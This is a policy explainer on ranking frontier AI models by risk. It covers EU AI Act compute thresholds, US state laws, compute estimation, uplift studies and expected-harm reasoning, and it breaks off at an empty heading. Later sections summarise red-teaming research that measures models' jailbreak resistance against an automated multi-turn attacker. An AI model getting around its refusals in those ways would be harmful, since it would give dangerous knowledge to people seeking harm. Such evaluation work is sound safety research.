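# Ranking frontier AI models by risk when their dangers are poorly understood

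## What ranking AI models by risk involves

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering medical questions and drafting letters, whereas a narrow model does only one, such as playing chess or ordering search results. Ranking frontier models by risk means sorting them by how much harm they might do, usually so that the more dangerous ones come with heavier legal duties.

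*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) traces the popularity of risk-based regulation to Britain in the 1990s, when policy makers thought that regulation was burdening industry and wanted regulators to spend their limited time where it mattered most. Regulators of food, medicine, banking and the environment have since adopted it. Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, two scholars of regulation on whom Fry draws, divide the regulator's work into five tasks: deciding who or what is at risk, deciding how much risk is tolerable, assessing the risk, sorting it into categories, and tying the categories to the regulator's own institutions and resources.

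European meat inspection is a simple case. The risk is to public health, inspectors look for bacteria such as *Salmonella*, and they further examine any animal or carcass with a warning sign. This works because people agree on what *Salmonella* does and how to find it. Regulators of frontier AI have no such agreement about what the dangers are or how to detect them, so they get stuck at the third task, assessing the risk.

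### Hazard, risk and deep uncertainty

A hazard is something a model can do, or a way it can fail, that could lead to harm. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, given who uses the model and what safeguards are in place.

A model's ability to explain a dangerous laboratory step in producing a virus is a hazard, even if it has not yet hurt anyone. For it to cause harm, someone who wants to hurt people has to ask, the safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring) have to fail, and the answer has to be right. The person then has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and succeed at the bench work. The number of people harmed depends on what the person has made and how quickly health authorities contain it.

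The likelihood of harm is the product of the likelihoods of these steps, each one estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

P(harm) = P(ill intent) × P(safeguards fail) × P(advice is right) × P(materials) × P(bench work succeeds)

As an invented example, suppose experts can say only that each of the five factors lies between 1 in 100 and 1 in 2. The product then lies between 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 32. Uncertainty about single steps multiplies in the same way in real estimates.

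Researchers have measured one part of this chain. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half had only the ordinary internet, while the rest also had leading models from mid-2025 with the safety classifiers switched off. Models of that period did very well on written tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. In the laboratory, however, the models made little difference to how many people finished. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

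So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, so its result does not show that the risk is zero. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial did not test how hard it is to get one.

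The trial may well understate what a novice could do today. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models had made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

Under deep uncertainty, people know too little to agree on the probabilities of possible harms, or even on what those harms are. In the virus example, experts know which harm they fear but disagree about its probability. They know less about loss of control, the scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in China, lists loss of control among the catastrophic risks whose triggering conditions are still not well enough understood. Fry argues that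 multiplying probability by impact works for regulators when somebody can list the outcomes and estimate how likely each one is, but that with frontier models both the outcomes and their likelihood are uncertain.

### Scores, rankings and tiers

A score gives each model or company a number, and a ranking puts them in order. A risk tier is a category with a fixed boundary and duties set in advance for whatever falls inside it.

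*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades twelve companies on the documents that set out how they will manage dangerous models. Seven of them get 0% for the involvement of internal audit, but that score does not oblige anyone to act. Ranking the twelve companies would show which one comes last. It would not show whether that company is dangerous or just less careful than other careful companies.

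The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, assigns each system to a tier using a score for how far it combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, beats any human at that task but is neither general nor autonomous, so it scores 1 and is in Tier 1. OpenAI's GPT-3 is also in Tier 1 because it was very general but not very competent. The later o3 was both general and competent, so it is in Tier 2.

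A tier comes with duties that are set before anyone knows which models will trigger them. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford memo that proposes a common standard, makes this part of the definition. A company planning a training run can look up which duties it will have, so it and the regulator don't have to negotiate safeguards when the product is finished and customers are waiting.

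Poor measurement does more damage in a system of tiers than in a league table. A score that is off by a few points is still roughly right, but near a boundary the same error can put a model in the wrong tier. A dangerous model may then escape every extra duty of the tier above, or a harmless one may have to meet them all.

### Uses, models and developers

A law can rank the uses of AI, the models themselves, or the companies that develop them. The EU's AI Act is the best-known ranking of uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk for AI systems. A system is a model together with the interface, filters and tools around it.

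The Act bans nine practices at its top level, "unacceptable risk", including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, takes effect in December 2026. The "high-risk" level covers uses such as scoring exams, sorting CVs, deciding on loans and assisting in surgery. According to Fry, the provider of a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment and register the system before selling it. The authorities and the deployers, meaning the organisations that use the system, then monitor it, and the deployers report serious incidents to the authorities. "Limited-risk" systems are subject to lighter transparency rules, and "minimal-risk" systems to none.

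This suits a program that sorts CVs, because it has one job and a regulator can work out whom it might hurt and how. A general-purpose model has no single job. The same model can help sort parcels in a warehouse, rank job applicants, and talk someone through the laboratory step described above. The first use belongs in the minimal category and the second in the high-risk category. The third fits neither, because making a weapon is not a registered product use. Ranking each model by its worst possible use would put nearly every general-purpose model at the top, so the ranking would no longer separate them. The developer often cannot settle which category applies, because other companies build their own products on its model.

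*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) made an early case for rules specific to frontier models, based on three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, misuse of a deployed model is hard to prevent, and it is hard to stop capabilities from spreading. All three arise from the model itself, regardless of what the customer bought it for. The Australian government faced the same problem when it considered an approach like the EU's. According to Fry, it favoured ranking by risk in its interim report but acknowledged that such a framework might miss the unpredictable risks of frontier models.

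The EU Act has separate provisions for general-purpose models and singles out those with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk from the capabilities of the most advanced models. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same phrase for the effects of widespread AI use on society, such as lost jobs.) A law that ranks models must first identify which ones it covers. The American think tank Third Way notes that laws most often do this by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A law can instead set duties according to a developer's characteristics or spending, an approach known as entity-based regulation.

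Ranking by use still makes sense for organisations that know what they are using a model for. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that public bodies classify each use by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the sector and whether an error can be reversed. A tax office can answer those questions about its own software, but the company that trained the underlying model mostly can't.

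### From training to release

A developer starts by collecting and cleaning vast amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while the model learns patterns from that data and stores them as numbers called weights. Post-training then refines the model with chosen examples and with rewards for good outputs, and developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Some tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, check whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. The developer next builds the model into a system (GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system). It can use the system internally, offer it to customers through an app or a programming interface, or publish the weights for anyone to download. The developer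 continues monitoring and updating after release, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

Development risk is the risk that a model poses while only its developer has access to it. A thief may steal the weights, or the model may go wrong while working on the company's own computers. Deployment risk is the risk that a model poses once outsiders can use it, including misuse and failures while customers are using it. Engineers call in-house use "internal deployment", but its risks belong under development risk because people outside the company see very little of such use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to govern internal deployment decisions as an open question.

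The distinction affects when a regulator has to rank a model. A tier assigned on the day of release comes too late to prevent a theft during training. Caputo and colleagues therefore want a preliminary tier before pre-training begins, based on a forecast from the planned compute, data and design. They also want new assessments at later stages.

### The question and the main answers

Regulators have to decide whether to sort frontier models into risk tiers when nobody can measure the models' dangers well, and where to place a model if the evidence is inconclusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the wider problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may impose rules that fail or do damage if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

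One answer is to set up tiers now and refine them later. Caputo and colleagues argue that even imperfect risk management could prevent serious harm, and that working towards a standard reveals where the measurements fall short. The World Internet Conference similarly wants capability thresholds set in advance and regularly reassessed wherever harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. This approach depends on the tiers being refined, because rough boundaries that nobody revisits would keep their errors and become legally binding.

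Others would treat every frontier model as high-risk until people understand it, because they see ignorance as a reason for caution. In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), Microsoft, itself an AI company, argues that the models which define the frontier may have novel capabilities and less understood risks, and that the law should require governments to test them before release. It does not ask for all of them to go into a top tier. A stricter version would put a model in the high tier by default whenever the evidence leaves its grade open, and would let the developer show that it belongs lower. The disagreement over this view is about whether being at the frontier is itself a sign of danger, and how much useful work the extra duties would delay.

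The remaining answer is not to rank models at all. Fry provides much of the argument for this, though without rejecting categories outright. Calling something "high risk" implies that somebody has estimated a probability, and for some AI systems nobody can. Deciding which harms count as serious also involves choosing whose interests matter, and a chart of risk levels can make that choice look like a calculation. Fry would have regulators use several instruments and respond as conditions change. Other proposals put the same duties on every frontier developer and grade no models. A defender of tiers can reply that a regulator with few inspectors has to choose which models to inspect first, and so ranks them whether or not the law requires it. The two sides then disagree about whether that ranking should be public, with duties attached, or left to the regulator's judgment.

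## Deciding which models count as frontier models

No regulator has enough people to test every AI model in depth. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A few days earlier, the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Regulators therefore start with a rough signal that is easy to check, and reserve detailed testing for the models identified this way.

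A rough signal will misclassify some models, and missing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a harmless one. A wrongly flagged model means some needless paperwork for its developer, and later testing can correct the error, but a missed model may never get that testing. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, point out that developers of models with systemic risk must monitor them after release and report serious incidents, while developers of other general-purpose models have no comparable duties. So it makes sense to set the first filter a little too wide, as long as staff can handle the number of models it flags.

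### Where a law can draw the line

Training compute is the usual criterion. Its advantage is that a developer knows the figure roughly before training starts, because it has to plan the run and secure the chips. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, calls compute easy to count and hard to fake. A model above a fixed compute threshold stays above it however good its competitors become.

A relative threshold compares each model with others. Rijo quotes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. For example, a new model in December 2026 would have to outperform every model that has been in wide use since December 2025 or earlier. Several models can qualify at once, and each stops qualifying when a better one has been in wide use for a year.

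A relative threshold keeps up with the frontier without anyone amending the law. But a model's rank can fall while its abilities stay the same. If the ten best models could all help someone make a weapon, a relative threshold might cover only the best three. It's also impossible to tell for certain before training whether a new model will qualify, because it has no scores to compare.

Capability tests measure something closer to the hazard itself. A test of how well a model helps with laboratory work could pick out a small model that does well and pass over a large one that does badly. However, someone has to run the tests on every candidate, and the virus trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that a good score does not always mean a model will help with the real task.

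The number of users and the developer's revenue are easier to obtain than test results. However, user numbers are available only after release. Revenue appears in a company's accounts, but it doesn't measure any particular model.

### Article 51 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act combines several of these lines. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", evaluated with appropriate technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

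Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the best general-purpose models on record. Article 51 adds an absolute threshold to this relative one by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A developer can rebut this presumption by arguing from the model's capabilities that it does not present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

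Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, justifies using training compute on the grounds that it was one of the relevant approximations for what a model could do when the Act came into force. The total includes compute used for everything the developer does before deployment to improve the model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material that another model writes).

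As models improve, the relative definition and the absolute presumption cover increasingly different sets of models. A model that used 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023 was among the best in the world. It now falls short of the most advanced models, so on a natural reading it no longer meets the Article 3 definition, but it is still above the compute threshold. The definition does not specify whether to compare a model with the best of its own time or the best of today.

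Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider when it designates a model individually:

- the number of parameters, or weights
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training compute
- the kinds of input and output that the model handles
- benchmark results, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, with a high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
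- the number of registered end users

The annex gives these criteria no weights. The Commission can therefore designate a small but unusually capable model, or a mediocre one that is widely used in Europe. As a result, a developer whose model falls below the compute threshold cannot be sure in advance how the Commission will treat it.

### The American state laws

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, whether integer or floating-point, which is ten times the EU figure. The law defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. The operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company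 becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run that it intends to take to that scale, so the law can apply before anyone knows what the model can do.

The heaviest duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The legislature wrote that it wanted to follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It added that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

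Revenue is an odd measure for this purpose, because a new company with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet on sale could train the world's largest model and still not count as "large".

New York's original law of December 2025 would have covered such a company. According to JD Supra, the law classed developers as large if they had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that bring the law close to California's and take effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that they replace the spending test with California's revenue test.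 The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same thresholds as California's law, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

Illinois also has a frontier law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The California and New York definitions do not let a regulator designate individual models, as the Commission can. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under either definition, whatever it can do.

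### Calculating training compute

For the kind of model behind most chatbots, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

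A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens has a training compute of 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold and below the American one. To reach 10^26, the developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens.

Training a model with 30 billion parameters on the same data takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24 operations, which is about a quarter of the EU threshold and less than 3% of the American one.

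The table lists these invented models alongside real ones, whose figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources used in AI development.

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California, New York)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, 30 billion parameters | 2.7 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Invented, 400 billion parameters | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
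| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26, speculative | Yes | Uncertain |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Epoch could make a precise estimate of Llama's compute because the model's parameter count and data set size are known. For Claude Opus 4, it gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, with the American threshold of 10^26 in the middle.

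### How many models are above each line

By June 2025 Epoch had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and Rijo reports that they came from 12 developers. Epoch listed another 22 that were probably below that threshold but might be above it. Only two of the 33 had estimates above 10^26, Grok-3 and, less certainly, Claude Opus 4. Many models have come out since, so both totals must now be higher. Epoch has since estimated that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, 50 times the EU threshold.

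Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. The middle projection assumes that the number of notable models released each year keeps growing by 18%. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, so the total for 2027 could turn out lower than 30. That total depends at least as much on the size of the largest training runs, which Epoch says has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

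These counts differ from the number of models a regulator would have to handle. Epoch counts all versions built on one training run as a single model. It also leaves out models that developers have never disclosed, although California's definition covers models that a company uses only internally.

Outsiders cannot always tell whether a model is above a compute threshold. The *AI Index Report* finds that developers of the most capable models increasingly withhold parameter counts and data set sizes. When those are missing, Epoch often infers compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose true compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One of those models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly puts the model above the EU threshold. To apply a compute threshold reliably,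 a regulator needs the developer's own records.

### The argument over the EU's line

The EU's threshold dates from 2023, and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In July 2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Two models from the French company Mistral were on Epoch's list, at roughly 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and a tenfold increase in the threshold would have put both below it. Bertuzzi also reported that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has warned about AI risk, supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the classification.

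Recital 111 gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust the compute threshold over time. More efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper, so more developers cross the threshold and the regulator has a reason to raise it. But better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it.

The right direction depends on what the line is for. If its purpose is to find the most advanced models, as the Article 3 definition implies, it has to rise with the frontier. If its purpose is to find every model that can do certain dangerous things, raising it releases models that are exactly as capable as they were the day before. The case for raising it is strongest on practical grounds, because 36 people can't examine every model above a line that the largest developers passed years ago. It would be stronger still if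 someone had shown that the released models were safe, and a compute figure cannot show that. (Whether being near the frontier is evidence of danger in the first place is a separate question.)

The Commission has not changed the compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made a review of the threshold one of the year's priorities and lowered the priority of work on systemic-risk criteria. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had still not committed to an update. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended dozens of the Act's provisions in July, did not change Article 51. In October, Rijo still gave the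 EU threshold as 10^25.

The Commission can act without a new law by adopting a delegated act. Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. If the Commission adopted a figure in December 2026, it would not apply before March 2027 unless both waived the waiting period.

### Capability and reach as further signals

The Commission can also supplement the compute threshold with benchmarks and other indicators. To help with this, its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, published six external studies in October 2025. One proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities, and another examines how safety benchmarks can help judge systemic risk. An agreed method for identifying high-impact capabilities would let the Commission apply the Article 3 definition directly and use compute only to decide which models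 to test.

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025) define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. They propose that developers above a reporting threshold supply figures on use through apps and programming interfaces, and they explain how to calibrate a trigger based on those figures. Their main example of a risk that grows with reach is bias. A model slightly biased against one group does little damage in a small pilot project but a great deal when millions of people rely on it, even if it is far from the frontier.

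Counting direct users leaves out people who are affected by a model but never interact with it, such as job applicants whose CVs it ranks. Users can also be hard to count. A developer that sells access through a programming interface may see one business customer and know little about the million people who use that customer's product. When a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can count the users.

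Reach also has little to do with catastrophic misuse, which a single user can cause. Because reach identifies a different danger, it is a useful addition to the compute threshold but cannot replace it.

### What training compute misses

Meyers and colleagues argue that compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models improve. They want the EU's AI Office to reconsider the role of compute. (Amazon and Microsoft, which both develop AI, were among the project's supporters, though the paper states the authors' own views.) They identify real gaps, some of which are easier to close than others.

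In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The 30-billion-parameter model in the example above could learn from the best model in the world, and the formula would still give 2.7 × 10^24 operations. The EU's method counts slightly more, because it includes the compute for generating synthetic data. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token. If a 400-billion-parameter teacher writes one trillion of the student's 15 trillion tokens, that adds 8 × 10^23 operations, which brings the student's total to 3.5 × 10^24, still well below the EU line. If the teacher writes all 15 trillion, the total is about 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the line. A developer can stay below it by using the teacher only for the examples that help most.

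JD Supra reports that New York's original law also covered models distilled from a larger one if the compute cost more than $5 million. The amended text has no such clause. Technology's Legal Edge explains that the European Commission's guidelines keep smaller variants of a larger model within the basic rules for general-purpose models, but that does not make them models with systemic risk.

Fine-tuning by another company raises a similar problem. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the EU's rule of thumb, under which a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, but a company could change a model's behaviour considerably with far less compute.

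Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computation when it runs. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or try many solutions and keep the best. At two operations per parameter per token, a 30-billion-parameter model uses 6 × 10^13 operations to write 1,000 tokens. Writing 100,000 tokens takes a hundred times as many, but the model's training compute stays the same. Epoch does not estimate the training compute of reasoning models from their benchmark scores, because the usual relationship between the two may not hold for them. Epoch thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, were all trained with fewer than 10^25 operations.

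The computation used to run a model depends on how customers use it, so regulators can't count it in advance. They could instead test each model with a generous allowance of computation, but they would first need another way to identify which models to test.

Small specialised biology models are the hardest to cover with a compute threshold. Epoch searched for biology models at or above 10^25 operations and found none. Lowering the threshold would not cover them, because the EU's rules apply to general-purpose models and the American ones to foundation models with broad training data. A model trained only on genetic sequences or protein structures may not meet either definition, whatever its size. To cover such models, a legislature would have to define them by their training data or by what they can do.

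## Judging whether frontier status is itself a sign of danger

Legislators single out frontier models so that someone will examine them. Some people go further and argue that a place at the frontier is itself evidence of danger. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, tend to grow with general ability.
2. As models improve, new abilities appear unpredictably.
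3. Testers find only some of what a model can do.
4. A new model has no record of use that might have exposed what the testers missed.
5. So a frontier model carries elevated risk before anyone has graded it.

The link between general and dangerous ability is a reason to expect more harm from a frontier model. The other premises are reasons to doubt any estimate of that harm, but doubt alone doesn't show that the risk is elevated.

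### The argument in 2023 and in 2026

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, defines frontier models as highly capable models that *could* have dangerous capabilities. They chose "could" because they wanted safety practices to apply before anyone knows what a model can do. They thought it prudent to assume that the next generation of models might pose severe risks to public safety, though they did not think the models then on the market did.

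Their case starts with the difficulty of predicting a new model's abilities. A model's average error falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes improved suddenly. (Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are.) A developer therefore has to design safeguards against uses it doesn't know about. If someone then steals or reproduces the model, criminals or hostile governments can gain an ability that the developer never noticed.

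Microsoft made a narrower version of the argument in December 2026, applying it only to the models that define the frontier. It supported public testing because these models are novel and because government expertise and sensitive data are especially valuable for examining them. Brad Smith, the company's president, warned that leaders would be "outrun by an intelligence no one fully understands", as Giella reported in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* (2026).

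Both versions use frontier status as a reason to start an assessment, without calling every frontier model dangerous. The 2023 researchers wanted a risk assessment to determine whether and how a developer releases a model, and Microsoft wants outside scrutiny to increase with risk.

### Expected harm, uncertainty and the case for looking

Someone who accepts the premises could conclude that a frontier model will do more harm on average, that its harm is harder to estimate, or that it deserves closer examination. People often treat these as a single conclusion, although each needs different support.

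Expected harm is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. More uncertainty raises it only if the outcomes spread further upwards than downwards. That happens with a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that can't fall below zero but can grow very large:

harm = m × e^(σZ)

Here m is the median (half of the outcomes are worse and half are milder), Z is a random draw from the standard bell curve, and σ (sigma) sets the width of the uncertainty. The average works out as:

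expected harm = m × e^(σ²/2)

If experts' middle estimate of the harm from a model is $100 million, the expected harm is $165 million when σ is 1 and $739 million when σ is 2.

| σ | Range containing 95% of outcomes | Mean as a multiple of the median | Share of expected harm from the worst 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | from 1/2.7 to 2.7 times the median | 1.13 | 13% |
| 1 | from 1/7 to 7 times the median | 1.65 | 26% |
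| 2 | from 1/50 to 50 times the median | 7.39 | 64% |

The mean rises because the uncertainty is multiplicative. Damage of twice the median is as likely as half the median, but doubling $100 million adds $100 million, while halving it removes only $50 million.

Symmetric uncertainty in dollars has no such effect. If the damage is equally likely to be $50 million above or below $100 million, the average is $100 million. Widening the gap to $90 million on each side leaves the average unchanged, because an equally likely milder outcome offsets each worse one.

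Estimates of catastrophic misuse are more like the lognormal case because they multiply several uncertain factors. In the invented virus example, each of the five factors was between 1 in 100 and 1 in 2. If the factors are independent, and experts think each is as likely to be between 1 in 100 and 1 in 50 as between 1 in 4 and 1 in 2, or within any other doubling in the range, the median probability of harm is about 1 in 570,000. The mean is about 1 in 32,000, 17 times as high.

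This reasoning holds the median fixed, but an expert's estimate may already be an average, in which case uncertainty about it does not raise the expected harm. If a disaster's size is known, someone certain that its probability is 3% and someone torn equally between 1% and 5% should expect the same harm. The multiplier also depends heavily on the rarest outcomes. At σ = 2, the worst 5% of outcomes account for nearly two-thirds of the expected harm, and nobody has data on how bad they would be for a frontier model. The figure of 7.4 therefore comes from the choice of curve, so a regulator could not defend it as a measurement.

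Uncertainty about a model's harm can justify testing it closely even when the uncertainty is symmetric and doesn't raise the expected harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $30 million and prevents all the harm from a model. If the regulator knows the harm would be $20 million, the safeguard isn't worth buying and a test would change nothing. Now suppose the harm is equally likely to be zero or $40 million. The expected harm is still $20 million, so without a test the regulator would skip the safeguard. With an accurate test, the regulator would buy the safeguard only when the harm would be $40 million, for an average cost of $15 million. That is $5 million less than the expected harm without a test, so the test is worth up to $5 million.

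### Whether dangerous abilities grow with general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this premise on 26 chat models. It combined 12 general benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one capability score per model. It then compared the models' ranking by that score with their ranking on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

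The study counts a high WMDP score as less safe, so a correlation of −100% would mean that every gain in general ability came with a loss of safety. The correlations with general ability were −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cybersecurity. The correlations with training compute were about as strong.

Part of this result comes from the choice of models, which ranged from a half-billion-parameter model to some of the best open models of the time. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between general benchmarks and warned that a wide spread of release dates raises such correlations, since models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. WMDP is also an exam, so models that do well on other exams do well on it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) points out that GPT-4 answered 60–75% of WMDP questions correctly,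 while studies of a range of models found that using them gave no significant advantage over using the internet alone.

Ren and colleagues also measured resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. More capable models were slightly less resistant, with correlations between −28% and −43%. General ability was a much weaker predictor of whether a model would reveal dangerous knowledge than of whether it had that knowledge.

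Newer models fit the same pattern. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve commercial models released between March 2023 and August 2026. They measured what each model knew about hazardous biology and chemistry, how well it resisted an automated attacker that changed its approach over several turns, and how usable its harmful answers were when it complied. Knowledge rose within every model family, with one small exception in biology among the Claude models. Among OpenAI's models, accuracy on the chemistry questions rose from 44% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 79.5% for GPT-5.5.

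Resistance depended much more on the developer. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had nearly identical knowledge scores, but Claude's defence score was 29.7 points higher on a 100-point scale. Much of that gap seems to come from a filter around the model. Claude Opus 4 returned empty replies in about two-thirds of the turns, and when Jin and colleagues counted only the scenarios without them, its lead shrank to about 9 points. Their automated judge also gave defence scores 23.8 points higher than human experts did, so the order of the models is more reliable than the size of the gaps.

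For cyberattacks, the evidence goes beyond exams. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has suggested offensive skill may be emerging as a by-product of better autonomy, reasoning and coding, which would explain why it grows without anyone aiming for it. But cyber skill and overall ability can improve at different rates. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a December 2025 model in overall ability but a February 2026 model in cyber ability.

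The gap can be larger among the very best models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and found Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another frontier model, was about three months ahead. The index can show a jump like this, but it cannot confirm that cyber ability grows with general ability, because the method scales every specialised index to rise at the same pace as the general one (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*).

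The first premise therefore holds as a broad tendency. A regulator can expect a frontier model to contain a greater amount of dangerous knowledge than a model from three years earlier. But the general scores of this year's five best models are little help in judging which is the most dangerous.

### Surprises, tests and records of use

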